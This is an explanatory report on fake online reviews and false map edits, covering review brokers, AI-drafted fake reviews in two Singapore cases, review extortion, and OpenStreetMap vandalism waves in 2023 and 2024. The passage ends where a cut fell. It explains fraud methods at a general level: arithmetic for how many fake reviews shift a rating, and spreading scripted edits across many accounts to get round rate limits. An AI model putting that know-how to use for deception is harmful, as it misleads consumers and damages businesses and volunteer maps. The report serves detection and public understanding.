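# Fake reviews and false map edits in bulk: how AI-assisted and coordinated campaigns work and how they are detected

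## What are crowdsourced reviews and maps, and how are they falsified?

Crowdsourced review sites and maps publish information that the public submits, mostly without pay. On Yelp and Trustpilot, customers rate businesses from one to five stars and describe their experiences. Google Maps combines such reviews with a map on which users can correct a shop's opening hours or add a missing café. OpenStreetMap is a free world map that volunteers draw and maintain, and anyone may copy its data into their own maps and apps. People use these services to choose a plumber or plan a route, and they rarely know who supplied the information.

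Anyone who can contribute to a review site or map can submit false information. Some people do it alone, for a joke or out of spite. Others run coordinated campaigns, in which many contributions that appear to come from separate people serve one person or group. Such campaigns often rely on sybil accounts, which are many accounts or devices that one party runs and presents as different people. How hard it is to get false contributions published depends partly on how a platform handles submissions before publishing them, which varies a good deal between platforms.

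### How a contribution reaches the public

Google Maps checks reviews automatically before publishing them. According to *How reviews on Google Maps work* (Leader, 2022), the software examines the text, the account's past behaviour, and recent activity around the business, such as a sudden run of reviews. If it finds no violation, the review can appear within seconds. Google continues to analyse the review afterwards, and users or business owners can report it to human moderators. Checking the account and the business is important because the text of a review rarely shows that it is fake, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

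After Yelp accepts a review, its software either recommends it or moves it out of the main list. Of the roughly 22 million reviews contributed in 2025, Yelp recommended about 70% and did not recommend 17%, its staff removed 11%, and reviewers withdrew 2%. The sorting puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. In *Auditing Yelp’s Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, Singhal and Pacheco (2025) found that Yelp disproportionately hides reviews by less established users.

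Google Maps handles facts about a place separately from opinions of it. Each business has a listing, called a Business Profile, with its name, location, telephone number and reviews. Any signed-in user can suggest a new name, address, phone number or website for a listing, or mark the business as closed. Google says it reviews all such edits, and a suggestion stays "pending" until Google accepts or declines it. Google (2016) asked other users to vote on pending suggestions and published those with enough support. Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*, announced emails that let verified owners look at important edits before they go live. To verify, an owner answers a call or text, replies to an email, shows the premises on video or enters a code from a postcard, and Google may then take up to five business days to decide.

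OpenStreetMap does not review edits before they go live. Its database holds three types of object. A node is a single point with a latitude and longitude, which might mark a bench. A way is an ordered list of nodes that forms a line, such as a road, or an outline, such as a building or lake. A relation groups related objects, such as the streets along a bus route. Tags are key-value pairs that describe what an object represents. For example, highway=residential marks a line as a residential street, and a name tag gives the street's name.

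A mapper changes these objects in an editing program. In JOSM, a common one, the changes stay on the mapper's own computer until the mapper uploads them, according to JOSM's *Changeset* help page. The upload forms a changeset, a bundle of edits by one user. A changeset can hold at most 10,000 objects and stay open for at most 24 hours, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Changeset* article. Most changesets have tags that give the purpose of the edit and the name of the software, and mappers who run scripts can add bot=yes. Mappers declare all of this themselves, so a vandal can write a reassuring comment.

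Once uploaded, the edit is part of the live database. Volunteers review it only afterwards, if at all, using viewers such as OSMCha. They can question the mapper in a public discussion or revert the edit, which means making a new edit that restores the earlier data. Reverting is fairly simple unless someone else has since changed the same objects, which makes it awkward. The Data Working Group, a team that the OpenStreetMap Foundation authorises to block accounts, handles serious cases.

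### Why the platforms accept strangers' contributions

Review sites and maps rely on the public mainly because of scale. Wichiencharoen reports in *How Google Maps protects against fake content* that the map has more than 250 million places, 300 million contributors a year and 20 million contributions a day. No staff could visit that many places, let alone return whenever one changes its hours. Trustpilot told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that its site becomes more useful to everybody as more consumers share opinions. According to Mapbox's *A Look at OpenStreetMap*, OpenStreetMap began with people walking their own towns with a GPS receiver and persuading friends to do the same. Its founders wanted to map the world without waiting for professional surveyors.

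Reviews and map edits from strangers are useful only if they are based on first-hand knowledge, independent of one another, and made in good faith. Google's *Prohibited & restricted content* requires a contribution to reflect a genuine experience of the place, and Trustpilot's *Who can write a review and when?* bars reviews from people to whom a business has offered an incentive. Independence matters because ten customers who separately complain of cold food are decent evidence about the kitchen, while ten accounts controlled by one person amount to one complaint at best. Google therefore bans content that one person posts, or asks others to post, from several accounts. OpenStreetMap's community guidelines ask mappers who find a strange edit to assume good intentions first, while keeping an eye on the account.

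A reader can verify none of this by looking at a star rating.

### What the falsifiers want

The most obvious motive for faking reviews is to raise one's own rating. Around 2022 the British consumer group Which? invented a company, Gold Lion Labs, and hired a review broker, a seller of fake reviews who recruits or controls the accounts that post them. Walsh reports in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* that the company had 19 reviews on Google within a week. Within three weeks it had 19 five-star reviews on Trustpilot and a score of 4.6, compared with an average of 3.6 in its category. Two of the Trustpilot reviews said in French that the company and its reviews were fake.

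The same account can praise one business and attack another. A sole trader told Which? that 11 false negative reviews on Facebook had cut his rating from five stars to under three overnight. Some came from profiles that had also recommended Gold Lion Labs. A rival is an obvious suspect, though Walsh names no culprit. Google forbids posting on a competitor's listing to damage its reputation.

In an extortion scheme, the attacker posts one-star reviews and then demands payment to remove them. Samantaray describes this as a new kind of scam that Google has upgraded its systems to stop. Businesses can also pressure customers. Walsh reports that a London law firm offered an unhappy client £300 towards a refund if the client took down a negative review. Removing such a review can make a firm's rating misleading even if every remaining review is genuine, so Which? treats manipulated reviews as a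 separate problem from fake ones.

Other schemes falsify the business itself. For example, someone lists a locksmith at an address where there is none, with a telephone number that reaches whoever created the listing. Yelp rejected more than 50,700 proposed business pages in the US and Canada in 2025 for spammy behaviour. It singles out locksmiths, garage-door repair, roadside assistance and plumbing, trades that people call in a hurry. It also removed over 1,340 pages linked to "lead generators", who use fake business pages to collect enquiries and sell them to the highest bidder.

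Some users rename places on Google Maps to make a political point, and others post angry reviews of businesses they have only read about. Leader cites reviews that criticised businesses for complying with vaccine mandates. Such reviews break the rule on first-hand experience, but a viral video can set off a flood of them without any organiser. Judged by counts alone, a spontaneous flood can look much like a coordinated campaign. OpenStreetMap has also been defaced, including in a series of attacks in 2023.

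Players of Pokémon Go, a phone game set on a map of the real world, concluded that it used OpenStreetMap data to decide where its creatures appeared. Some drew parks and lakes that did not exist, to attract creatures rather than to damage the map. In *Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap*, Neis (2017) reports finding several such cases in the United States during a few weeks of checking suspicious edits.

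### Fake, AI-written or merely mistaken

A fake review is one that does not reflect a real experience of the product or business, whoever or whatever wrote it. British law takes a similar view, and the *Fake reviews guidance* from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) defines a fake review as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". A review written by a language model, a program that generates text, may be fake, but it could also be an honest account by a diner who used the model to write better English than they could alone. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) raises this possibility while also warning of the harm from AI-made reviews at scale.

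Platforms have different rules on AI-written contributions. Yelp prohibits reviewers from using outside AI tools to write reviews, and in 2025 it filtered out nearly half a million that showed signs of AI. That figure counts breaches of Yelp's rule, and an unknown share of those reviews will have come from real customers. Google's rules focus on whether a contribution reflects genuine experience. Google offers contributors photo captions drafted by its Gemini model, according to *3 updates that make contributing to Maps easier*. Android Authority's *Google Maps community edits could soon get a major Gemini makeover* (2026) describes a test version that lets people suggest map edits by chatting with Gemini. Even an accurate detector of AI text therefore cannot show whether a review is fake.

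On maps, the corresponding distinction is between vandalism and error, which differ in intent. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Vandalism* article excludes simple mistakes from vandalism, though both may need a revert. If an edit is probably innocent, the guidelines suggest writing to the mapper and waiting 24 to 48 hours. If a significant number of edits are provably malicious or obscene, volunteers revert them before asking questions.

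Intent is hard to infer from map data. Neis looked at roughly 1,200 changesets, commented on 283 and classed 45% of those as related to vandalism. That percentage does not describe the map as a whole, because he had looked for suspicious edits. Only 20 of the mappers he wrote to replied, and several said they had not realised their changes would go live. In South Africa, he found new volunteers on humanitarian mapping projects deleting buildings and redrawing them, which looked alarming but was due to poor training. The wiki's *Vandalism detection* page lists new users and large numbers of deletions among its warning signs, with the caution that no single criterion means anything alone.

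### Why volume matters

One fake review seldom changes much. Suppose a business has n reviews with an average of r stars, and its owner wants an average of t. After adding k fake five-star reviews, the total number of stars is nr + 5k and the number of reviews is n + k, so the owner needs

(nr + 5k) / (n + k) = t, which gives k = n(t − r) / (5 − t).

A business with 40 reviews averaging 3.8 needs 40 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 28.6 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.3, so the owner must buy 29. At £4 each, the lowest price Walsh found, that costs £116. A business with 400 reviews at the same average would need 286. A higher target also raises the number sharply. Taking the original 40 reviews to 4.8 requires 200 fakes, because a five-star review is only 0.2 above that target.

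Lowering a rating takes far fewer fake reviews than raising it, because a one-star review is far below a good average. The same reasoning gives n(r − t) / (t − 1) for the number of one-star fakes needed. Eight are enough to lower a 4.3 average from 40 reviews to below 3.8. The sole trader's case is consistent with this. If all 11 attackers gave one star and the rating was a plain average, he had at most ten reviews before the attack.

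Actual scores are more complicated. Trustpilot, for instance, also considers the age and number of reviews. If a platform removes half of the fakes, the owner in the example has to order 58 to keep 29. But ordering more makes the buyer easier to detect, because dozens of five-star reviews in a month look odd on a page that took years to collect 40.

### How to measure a detector

Detection can fail by missing fakes or by flagging honest contributions. Take an invented set of 10,000 reviews, of which 1,000 are fake:

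| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 items, of which 1,000 are fake, and flags 1,250, of which 800 are fake. Prevalence is the true share of fakes among all items, 10%. Recall is the share of fakes that the detector flags, 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are fake, 800 of 1,250, or 64%. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that the detector flags, 450 of 9,000, or 5%.

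Precision depends heavily on the share of reviews that are fake. If only 100 of the 10,000 reviews are fake, the same detector, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, catches 80 fakes and flags 495 honest reviews, so precision falls to about 14%. A detector that does well on a test set where half the reviews are fake may therefore be close to useless on a site where fakes are rare.

Researchers often condense these numbers into summary scores. *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (2022), for example, compares detectors by accuracy and F1 score. Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly. It is 93.5% in the table, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is about 71% in the table, and would be zero for a detector that flagged nothing.

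The whole table is available only for a test set. A platform knows how many items it flagged but not how many fakes it missed, so it cannot observe prevalence or recall directly. Samantaray reports that Google blocked or removed over 292 million policy-violating reviews in 2025. That figure corresponds roughly to the 1,250 in the bottom row, but it also includes reviews that broke other rules.

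## How are fake reviews produced in bulk, and what has AI changed?

A business that wants dozens of fake reviews can write them itself or buy them from a broker. A broker has to find clients, and then someone must write the reviews, obtain accounts or recruit people who have them, post the reviews, and replace any that the platform removes. Generative AI has made the writing almost free. It helps much less with the rest, because a language model cannot produce an account with a believable past, a purchase record, or a visit to the place being reviewed. The trade was already large before AI could write a passable review, and much of it still works as it did then.

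### Paying customers to post

The best-documented part of the trade is in reviews of Amazon products. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2020) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers look for people to post five-star reviews. Between late March and October 2020, they found about 23 such groups on an average day, with about 16,000 members each and 568 new requests per group per day. That is roughly 13,000 requests a day, though a request may not lead to a review and sellers could post the same product more than once. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

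The buyer orders the product, posts a five-star review and then gets a refund through PayPal. Several agents who arrange these deals told Which? (2022) that the refund would come only after the glowing review, so the buyer risks not being repaid. Several agents opened with the same message, which suggests that they had one boss or were one person with several profiles.

For most products, reviewers received only a refund. About 15% of the products that He and colleagues sampled also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15. The refund mostly returns money the seller received from the sale, so the seller's net cost is the product, Amazon's fees and any commission.

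These reviewers own the product, but their reviews are fake because they agreed on the rating before the parcel arrived. Amazon marks the reviews as "Verified Purchase" because the purchases were real. Sellers in the groups wanted reviewers in the United States who had an Amazon account and had written other reviews.

Most of the roughly 1,500 products in the sample were neither new nor badly rated. The products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw them in a group, half had at least 45 reviews, and only 94 were in their first month on Amazon. Their sellers used the service to raise an already decent rating, which does not take many reviews. By the formula in the previous section, a product with 45 reviews averaging 4.5 needs 12 more five-star reviews to reach 4.6. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less.

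For *The Fault in the Stars*, Oak and Shafiq (2021) posed as buyers in Facebook groups, and eight agents sent them spreadsheets listing about 1,600 products in all. Some of the files also contained slides and videos for training new agents, and leader boards showing how many reviews each agent had obtained and the bonus earned. Agents call the buyers "jennies". A jenny sends a screenshot of the order and later one of the published review, and the seller checks both before paying the agent and refunding the jenny. Agents also coach jennies on how to make the purchase look ordinary.

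Amazon had delisted only one or two of these products (0.1%). Where it had removed individual reviews, new ones quickly replaced them. Oak and Shafiq also surveyed 38 agents and 36 jennies, chosen from the most active members of a Facebook group with 900,000 members. Their answers describe how committed participants work and are a poor guide to occasional ones.

Facebook has since promised to crack down. Walsh, in *Facebook fake review groups targeting Amazon, Google and Trustpilot*, looked for such groups again one spring and quickly found 14. In *Five Stars Only*, an October 2026 report from the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) writes that sellers and business owners still openly solicit five-star reviews, often on Facebook, in exchange for free products or commissions. The group campaigns for tougher rules for platforms, but on this point its account agrees with the earlier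 academic work.

### Brokers who bring the accounts

Reviews of local businesses are simpler to fake. A Google Maps review does not require a purchase through Google, so a broker needs only accounts and does not have to find or refund real customers.

Xealme, the broker that sold Which? its reviews for the invented company Gold Lion Labs, claimed to have produced nearly 16,000 reviews for 570 customers, or about 28 each. It reused accounts for different clients. All the reviewers of Gold Lion Labs had also given five stars to the same Mexican restaurant in Oregon. On Facebook, Walsh found 168 businesses linked by reviews from the same 19 profiles. One profile had reviewed a mobile mechanic in west London, a bed shop near Leeds, a wheel repair service in Texas, a bail bondsman in Connecticut and a removal firm in Canada.

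A broker can avoid such a trail by using each account once, but then the account has no history at all. Walsh found what may be an example on Trustpilot, where one business had a score of 4.9 from 974 reviews. Accounts that had reviewed nothing else had left 91% of its five-star ratings. Plenty of honest customers also write only one review, so none of these accounts looks odd on its own, but 91% is a high share. A broker that wants accounts with a plausible history has to pay for better ones.

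Suppliers seem to find clients easily. Walsh found dozens of sites that sell Google reviews by searching on Google. Foran (2026), in *Did these high-profile Hollywood celebrities really provide online reviews*, describes "fake review rings" abroad that sell positive reviews to a business and negative ones to its competitors. The reviews in the headline were of a Toronto window company and appeared under the names of film stars, so some suppliers make little effort to make their reviews believable.

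In Singapore, CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) identified six businesses, including a law firm, a funeral home and a private investigator, that had used two suppliers of fake reviews. *Inside Singapore's fake review trade* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the country's competition regulator has also found restaurants, doctors and tuition agencies among the buyers, and that reviews are listed at S$1 to S$2 each. AI can draft a broker's advertisements and sales messages, but it saves little when customers are already searching for the service.

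### Writing the reviews

People who post fake reviews for a living have to write something different each time, preferably something that fits the business. Those who do this for a few pounds are not always careful or loyal, as the French-language reviews of Gold Lion Labs showed.

Researchers automated the writing of fake reviews some years before chatbots became common. In 2017 Yuanshun Yao and colleagues published *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*. ("Crowdturfing" means hiring a crowd of people to fake grassroots opinion.) They trained a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model that reads and writes text in sequence, on Yelp reviews. The network generated a general review, and a second step adapted its wording to the target restaurant. Neither the statistical detectors of the day nor the people surveyed could tell the results from real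 reviews, and the people surveyed also rated the generated reviews as useful.

Another advantage, according to the paper, is that a program can produce reviews at whatever pace the attacker likes, whereas hired crowds tend to post in bursts, which makes them easier to catch. The experiment tested only the text, however, and an attacker would still have needed accounts to post it.

Yao's team had to collect reviews, train a model and build a step that adapted the generated reviews to the target business. Anyone who can describe a business can now get fake reviews from a commercial chatbot without doing any of this. The chatbot can also write in many languages and produce fifty reviews of the same business as easily as one. Brokers can use it to supply finished text instead of relying on posters to write their own.

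### The Reputifly case

On 30 September 2026 the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore announced the outcome of its largest fake-review investigation so far by number of businesses involved. Julian Tung Yan Kai, the sole director of the digital marketing company Reputifly, had supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses. According to The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026), Tung began in or before 2023 and sold the reviews through two websites, BuyReviewSG and GetReviewSG.

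Clients bought packages of reviews, which went up at intervals on Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor, Carousell, Yelp and Trustpilot. They could also use a rating calculator, which presumably did the kind of sum shown in the previous section. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) adds that clients had a dashboard that drew on their business's genuine reviews to help them manage their ratings.

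AI wrote the fake reviews. The commission found that the text included local detail and deliberate imperfections, since customers don't usually polish a quick review of their lunch. Tung then recruited people on Telegram, a messaging app, and paid them to post the reviews. Reputifly replaced reviews that platforms removed, up to a cap of 30%.

The cap on replacements is informative because it was part of what the client was buying. A promise to replace removed reviews makes sense only if the broker expects to lose some, and a cap protects the broker when a platform removes most of them. If the cap applied to the number of reviews ordered, a client who bought 100 and lost 50 would get 30 replacements, leaving 80. If the platform then removed half of the replacements, the client would end up with 65. The cap does not show how many reviews the platforms actually caught. To replace a review,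 the broker has to pay another poster, while the new text costs almost nothing.

Tung admitted generating the content, recruiting and paying the reviewers, and taking steps to make the reviews look authentic. In the first phase, the commission dealt with 47 of the clients, and 45 of them admitted buying fake reviews and agreed to stop, remove the reviews and publish apologies. The other two declined the commission's terms, and it is still investigating them. A second phase covers the remaining clients and other businesses that may have bought reviews.

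The reviews were hard to remove, even when a client gave the platforms strong evidence by reporting its own reviews as fake. Harmony Funeral Care said on the day of the announcement that four of its fake reviews were still visible, although it had reported all four. AsiaOne's *Businesses apologise after consumer watchdog uncovers fake review operation* (2026) reports that the company had resorted to replying publicly that the reviews did not describe real customers' experiences.

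### The Lambency case

Lambency Detailing, a Singapore car-grooming business, did not use a broker. Its owner, Quantum Globe, admitted posting fake five-star reviews for two years on Sgcarmart, a site for buying and selling cars that also has pages for related businesses. It wrote them with ChatGPT and attributed them to real customers. CCCS, as the same regulator was then abbreviated, describes the case in *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025).

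The investigation began in January 2025, after a customer found a review under her name that she had not written. The regulator then contacted other customers, and seven confirmed that fake reviews had appeared with their names, vehicle registration numbers and photographs of their cars. Quantum Globe had based each review on the work it had done for that customer. The opinions were invented, but the customers, cars and jobs were real, so a reader who checked those details would have found them correct.

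Posting was easy because Sgcarmart offered businesses a QR code through which customers could leave feedback without an account on Sgcarmart, Facebook or Google. Quantum Globe used the code to post reviews itself. After the investigation, Sgcarmart's owner said it was considering confirmation by text message or email. The regulator also used software to find mass postings of suspicious five-star reviews on certain dates, so Quantum Globe had not been very careful about timing.

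It is somewhat unclear how far AI was responsible. In a press statement quoted by The Business Times, Lambency said employees had written the reviews "without proper disclosure" and did not mention ChatGPT in that sentence. The two accounts are compatible if employees used the chatbot, but they leave different impressions.

CCCS's *Loft Home Furnishing Caught Posting Fake Customer Reviews* describes an earlier case in which a group of furniture companies posted fake, glowing reviews on its own website. The reviews used the initials of at least seven real customers and photographs of the furniture in their homes, and the regulator's account does not mention AI. Lambency's method was almost the same, except that ChatGPT wrote the reviews. They were credible because they used customer data, which any business with a booking system already has.

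### What remains scarce

The price of fake reviews does not seem to have collapsed since AI became able to write them, though the evidence is thin. A sharp fall would be expected if writing had been a large part of the cost. Which? found reviews from £4 in about 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Four years later, CNA reported S$5 (roughly £3) per post in Singapore, although Rahman's listings were much cheaper at S$1 to S$2. The comparison is rough at best, because the figures come from different countries, platforms and brokers, and descriptions of listings do not always make clear whether the amount is what the client pays or what the poster earns.

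A fake review costs at least what the poster is paid. Barrientos, in *$5 Fake Google Reviews Gig Exposed as Front for Sophisticated Crypto Scam*, describes a Telegram operation that paid people $5 for each fake Google review of a hotel. It had 16,800 subscribers and had sent out about 6,000 requests since March. At that rate, getting the text for free would save a broker very little. But $5 may be more than an ordinary broker would pay, because the organisers went on to target the same workers with a cryptocurrency investment scam, and the review work may have served to find victims as much as to sell reviews.

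A language model can write a detailed Amazon review, but it can't supply the purchase record. To get the "Verified Purchase" label, someone has to pay for the product and receive it. Google Maps has no such label, so the account's history has to make the visit plausible. An account that has reviewed both a mechanic in London and a bail bondsman in Connecticut would look suspicious even if its reviews were better written. Real people recruited on Telegram are useful to brokers partly because they already have phones, accounts and a history of ordinary activity.

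An AI agent, a program that can operate a website on a user's behalf, might in principle also take over the posting. Neither Singapore case is an example, since Tung paid people to post and Quantum Globe submitted its reviews through a form that did not require an account. Osborne mentions specialised websites that coordinate "individuals or bots", but bots are much older than language models. Oak and Shafiq write that automated programs wrote and posted many of the early fake reviews, and that detectors caught them through their bursts of activity and repetitive text. An agent could vary its text and timing better than those programs did, but it would still have to sign in with an account.

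### Review extortion

The extortion schemes reported in the Singapore press in 2025 and 2026 barely needed text. Gain City, a chain of electrical shops, noticed a rise in one-star reviews on Google in June 2026, and almost none of them had a comment. Chen (2026), in *Gain City flooded with negative 1-star Google reviews over 2 weeks*, reports that two or three days later strangers began to message the chain's showrooms on WhatsApp, using the phone numbers on its Google listings, and offered to get the reviews removed. One said payment could wait until the reviews were gone.

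Sommar Beauty Spa had the same experience in a different order. On 8 June 2026 a self-described "Google review removal expert" sent the company screenshots of its negative reviews, some legitimate and some fake. One, translated from Indonesian, read "Ugly, it has legs." The company did not answer, and more one-star reviews soon began to arrive. By 15 June its co-founder, Melinda Khor, had counted 13 or 14. Mothership confirmed in *S'pore beauty chain hit by chain of dubious 1-star Google reviews* (2026) that most came from accounts that had reviewed nothing else. Khor could not match the names to any customer records.

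Nobody has proved that the people offering help had posted the reviews. A firm that removes bad reviews has a legitimate reason to contact businesses that have just received them, and the person messaging Khor had not demanded money. The timing is still suspicious, particularly at Sommar, where the offer came before the reviews. In November 2025 the chef of Restaurant Ibid, another Singapore business, received an explicit demand for a fee after about 11 one-star reviews.

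Eleven one-star reviews are enough to hurt a small business. If the rating is a plain average, they lower a perfect five-star listing with 40 reviews to 4.1, but one with 400 reviews only to 4.9. Some of Gain City's showrooms dropped from 5 to 4.9. Extortionists can also use new accounts, which sellers of five-star reviews have to worry about. A blank one-star review from a new account lowers the average until it is removed, and a few days may be long enough to frighten the owner into paying.

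Khor submitted a Merchant Extortion Report, Google's form for such cases, and went to the police. By 15 June, a week after the first message, Google had removed two of the reviews.

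## How are crowdsourced maps attacked?

Someone who fakes a review has to pass as a customer. Someone who wants to damage OpenStreetMap needs only an account and an edit, because the project publishes edits first and checks them later. In 2023 vandals exploited this with scripts, small programs that make the same kind of change to thousands of objects. Google Maps reviews edits before publishing them, and the people who falsify it are often after money, which they make by inventing businesses or taking over the listings of real ones. (Users can also mislead navigation apps with false traffic reports, but those leave the map itself unchanged.)

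### The Russian names, summer 2023

An object in OpenStreetMap can have names in several languages. The tag name:ru holds the Russian name, which apps can show to people who read Russian. In the summer of 2023, vandals removed these tags from objects worldwide or replaced names with their own text. One large wave began on 20 August at 20:28 UTC, according to *Horrors are written on the maps of Russia*, a thread on the project's forum. At eleven the next morning, central Moscow still had labels such as "Rouble is dead", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Unknown people change place names on Open StreetMap maps in Moscow* (2023). Another label gave a death toll for Russian soldiers in Ukraine.

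According to another forum thread, *How about limit new accounts?*, a moderator was blocking about 4,500 of the vandals' accounts. snoozingnewt (2023), a mapper, soon put the figure above 4,600, and by about 25 August it was around 6,500. These counts include some accounts that had not yet done anything, because the moderators had learned to recognise likely vandals in advance. They once blocked 333 accounts in one go.

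Counts of damaged objects are less complete. One mapper searched for a single slur and found it on about 57,000 objects. Another mentioned waves of edits that had deleted names from more than 400,000 objects, in *The new rate limiting prevents participants to Missing Maps mapathons from saving*, but gave no dates.

The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q3 2023* (DWG stands for Data Working Group) gives the fullest description of the method. The accounts had apparently been created automatically, and scripts made most of the edits. A mapper who examined one batch found that every new name was in capital letters and had nothing in common with the name it replaced. Many of the usernames were odd mixes of upper- and lower-case letters.

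Other user names imitated those of real mappers, so a volunteer skimming recent edits might let a false one pass or blame the wrong person. The group also received unfounded complaints about people helping to repair the map. Some of the complaints may have been honest mistakes, since restoring thousands of names looks a lot like vandalising them. Some of the bot accounts sent mappers hundreds or thousands of messages within minutes.

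Afterwards the vandals usually deleted their accounts to make the edits harder to revert. Deletion leaves the edits in place but replaces the user name with a number, so volunteers can no longer look up the vandal by name. In October 2023 someone searched the changeset records by number instead and found two accounts, 20481051 and 20481052, with 468 and 1,526 changesets. Each had used two names before it was deleted. The consecutive numbers suggest that one person registered both accounts, one after the other.

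By that October the map had about 150,000 fewer Russian name tags (name:ru) than before, but some of the removals were legitimate. Ukrainian towns had renamed streets since the Russian invasion of 2022, and some of the "Russian" names were only clumsy transliterations of Ukrainian ones. Ukrainian mappers had discussed deleting those transliterations in bulk and broadly rejected the idea. Anyone repairing the damage had to tell vandalism from properly discussed deletions, which looked the same in the data.

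The Data Working Group credits restrictions on creating accounts, and limits on what new accounts could do, with eventually ending these waves.

### Israel and the eastern Mediterranean, October 2023

The next big attack came two weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, while Israel was bombing Gaza. Grinberger and Minghini (2024) reconstructed it from chat messages, forum threads and technical discussions in *What happens when VGI is threatened* (VGI is volunteered geographic information, or maps that the public makes). On 20 October, two members of the Israeli mappers' Telegram group reported offensive comments on their recent edits. One of them noticed that the commenter was also deleting and distorting map data. The group didn't realise until the next day that three newly registered accounts were doing this on a large scale and leaving comments that denied Israel existed.

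The Data Working Group banned the accounts, but new ones replaced them over the next few days, and together the accounts made tens of thousands of similar edits. One list of those involved had 17 names, far fewer than the thousands in August. They could still do a lot of damage because OpenStreetMap did not yet limit how much a new account could edit. Some uploads changed 10,000 objects, the most a single changeset can hold.

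One Saturday evening, a newly registered account deleted most of Tel Aviv from the map, leaving an empty grey area where the streets had been, according to Calcalist's *Anti-Israel activists attempt to 'wipe Tel Aviv off the map'*. Israeli mappers noticed quickly, and an experienced user with administrative powers blocked the account for ten years. Ben-Tzion Macales, who had been mapping for over a decade, told the paper that the loss would have been severe without a way to restore earlier data, since mappers had spent years adding the city's details. Another user retaliated by redrawing the map so that Israel "annexed" part of the Gaza Strip, and volunteers had to undo that edit as well.

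The damage spread beyond Israel to Crete, Cyprus and Turkey, although the attackers do not seem to have targeted Crete. Their scripts picked random objects that crossed the area of Israel, and some of these, such as coastlines, extended far outside it. Distorting a long coastline in one place can spoil the map along the rest of it. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q4 2023*, volunteers improved their repair scripts during the attack and could clean up much faster towards the end.

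### White lines across the world, 2024

In April 2024, at least three accounts vandalised OpenStreetMap, and white lines and abusive street names appeared across its standard map. A moderator explained the likely cause in *The "OSM Standard tile layer" looks wrong (white lines, abusive comments etc.)*. After complaints, the moderator had blocked a mapper and reverted many of that person's scripted edits. The mapper sent messages in reply, and a new account began vandalising the map immediately afterwards. The moderator acknowledged that the timing could be a coincidence, but had seen the same sequence before with the same person.

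The lines were easy to make because the map draws a street by joining up its nodes. If a vandal moves one node of a Bavarian street to another continent, the map draws the street all the way there and back, which can deface the map for people thousands of kilometres away. According to *Have you spotted vandalism on openstreetmap.org?*, a notice for puzzled users, the vandals moved single nodes of some streets around the globe and also changed street names.

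On 16 May, three accounts each made a harmless edit in eastern Europe within seven minutes of each other. About 20 minutes later, all three began vandalising the map worldwide at the same time.

*Praise of the Data Working Group* (2024), the foundation board's thanks to the volunteers, gives the best figures for the June attack. On the evening of 12 June somebody registered at least 24 accounts, apparently by hand. Between 04:20 and 05:22 UTC the next morning, these accounts uploaded 17,763 object versions, or nearly five a second. The database stores a new version of an object each time someone changes it. By 05:59 the total was 19,779.

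A limit on new accounts may explain why the vandal used 24 of them. After the October attack, OpenStreetMap limited accounts to 1,000 edits an hour in their first day, according to HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers*. If that limit still applied in June, the vandal needed about 18 accounts to edit as fast as they did.

The vandalism lasted 1 hour and 39 minutes, and the clean-up took a further 3 hours and 14 minutes, partly because other mappers tried to help. If one vandal account renames a street and a second renames it again, undoing the second edit restores the first false name and makes the street look repaired. Fifteen otherwise uninvolved mappers tried to revert changesets in the hours after the attack and frequently restored vandalised versions in this way. The notice for users therefore asks people to report such damage rather than fix a few streets themselves. Further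 rounds followed until 18 June, but the volunteers often ended those in under an hour.

Board minutes from the OpenStreetMap Foundation (2024) suggest that one person was behind the June attack. The foundation tracked the vandal down, and someone phoned him at home, in his own language, to ask him to stop.

One person could therefore keep a worldwide project busy for most of a week. In *Cyber attacks in the OSM space*, a forum debate that followed the 2024 attacks, one mapper called this a power imbalance that others would exploit, since a little of an attacker's time can waste a lot of everyone else's. Another thought "attack" was too grand a word for crude nationalism, or for people sulking after being thrown out of the project. That mapper expected governments to attack the map some day but said none had yet. Both could be right, but the crudeness is not very reassuring, because crude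 methods were enough to disrupt the project.

Vandals sometimes use established accounts. The Data Working Group once blocked an established mapper's account because a vandal seemed to have taken it over, probably with a password the owner had reused from another site. In late 2023 the group dealt with a troll in Germany who made ordinary-looking edits to hide vandalism, such as buildings drawn to spell out names. Detectors of fake reviewers also have to deal with this tactic, known as camouflage.

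Evidence from 2025 is much weaker. Maps Man (2025) wrote in *Bot destroying powerlines* in July that bots had removed many sections of power line across China from the map, but gave no examples. An experienced mapper replied that the Data Working Group would need examples, and a month later someone else was still asking for them. Bots may have removed the lines, but a clumsy bulk import or a careless mapper could leave similar gaps.

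### How false data outlives its correction

A revert repairs OpenStreetMap's own database. Most people see the data somewhere else, and each copy has its own timetable for updates.

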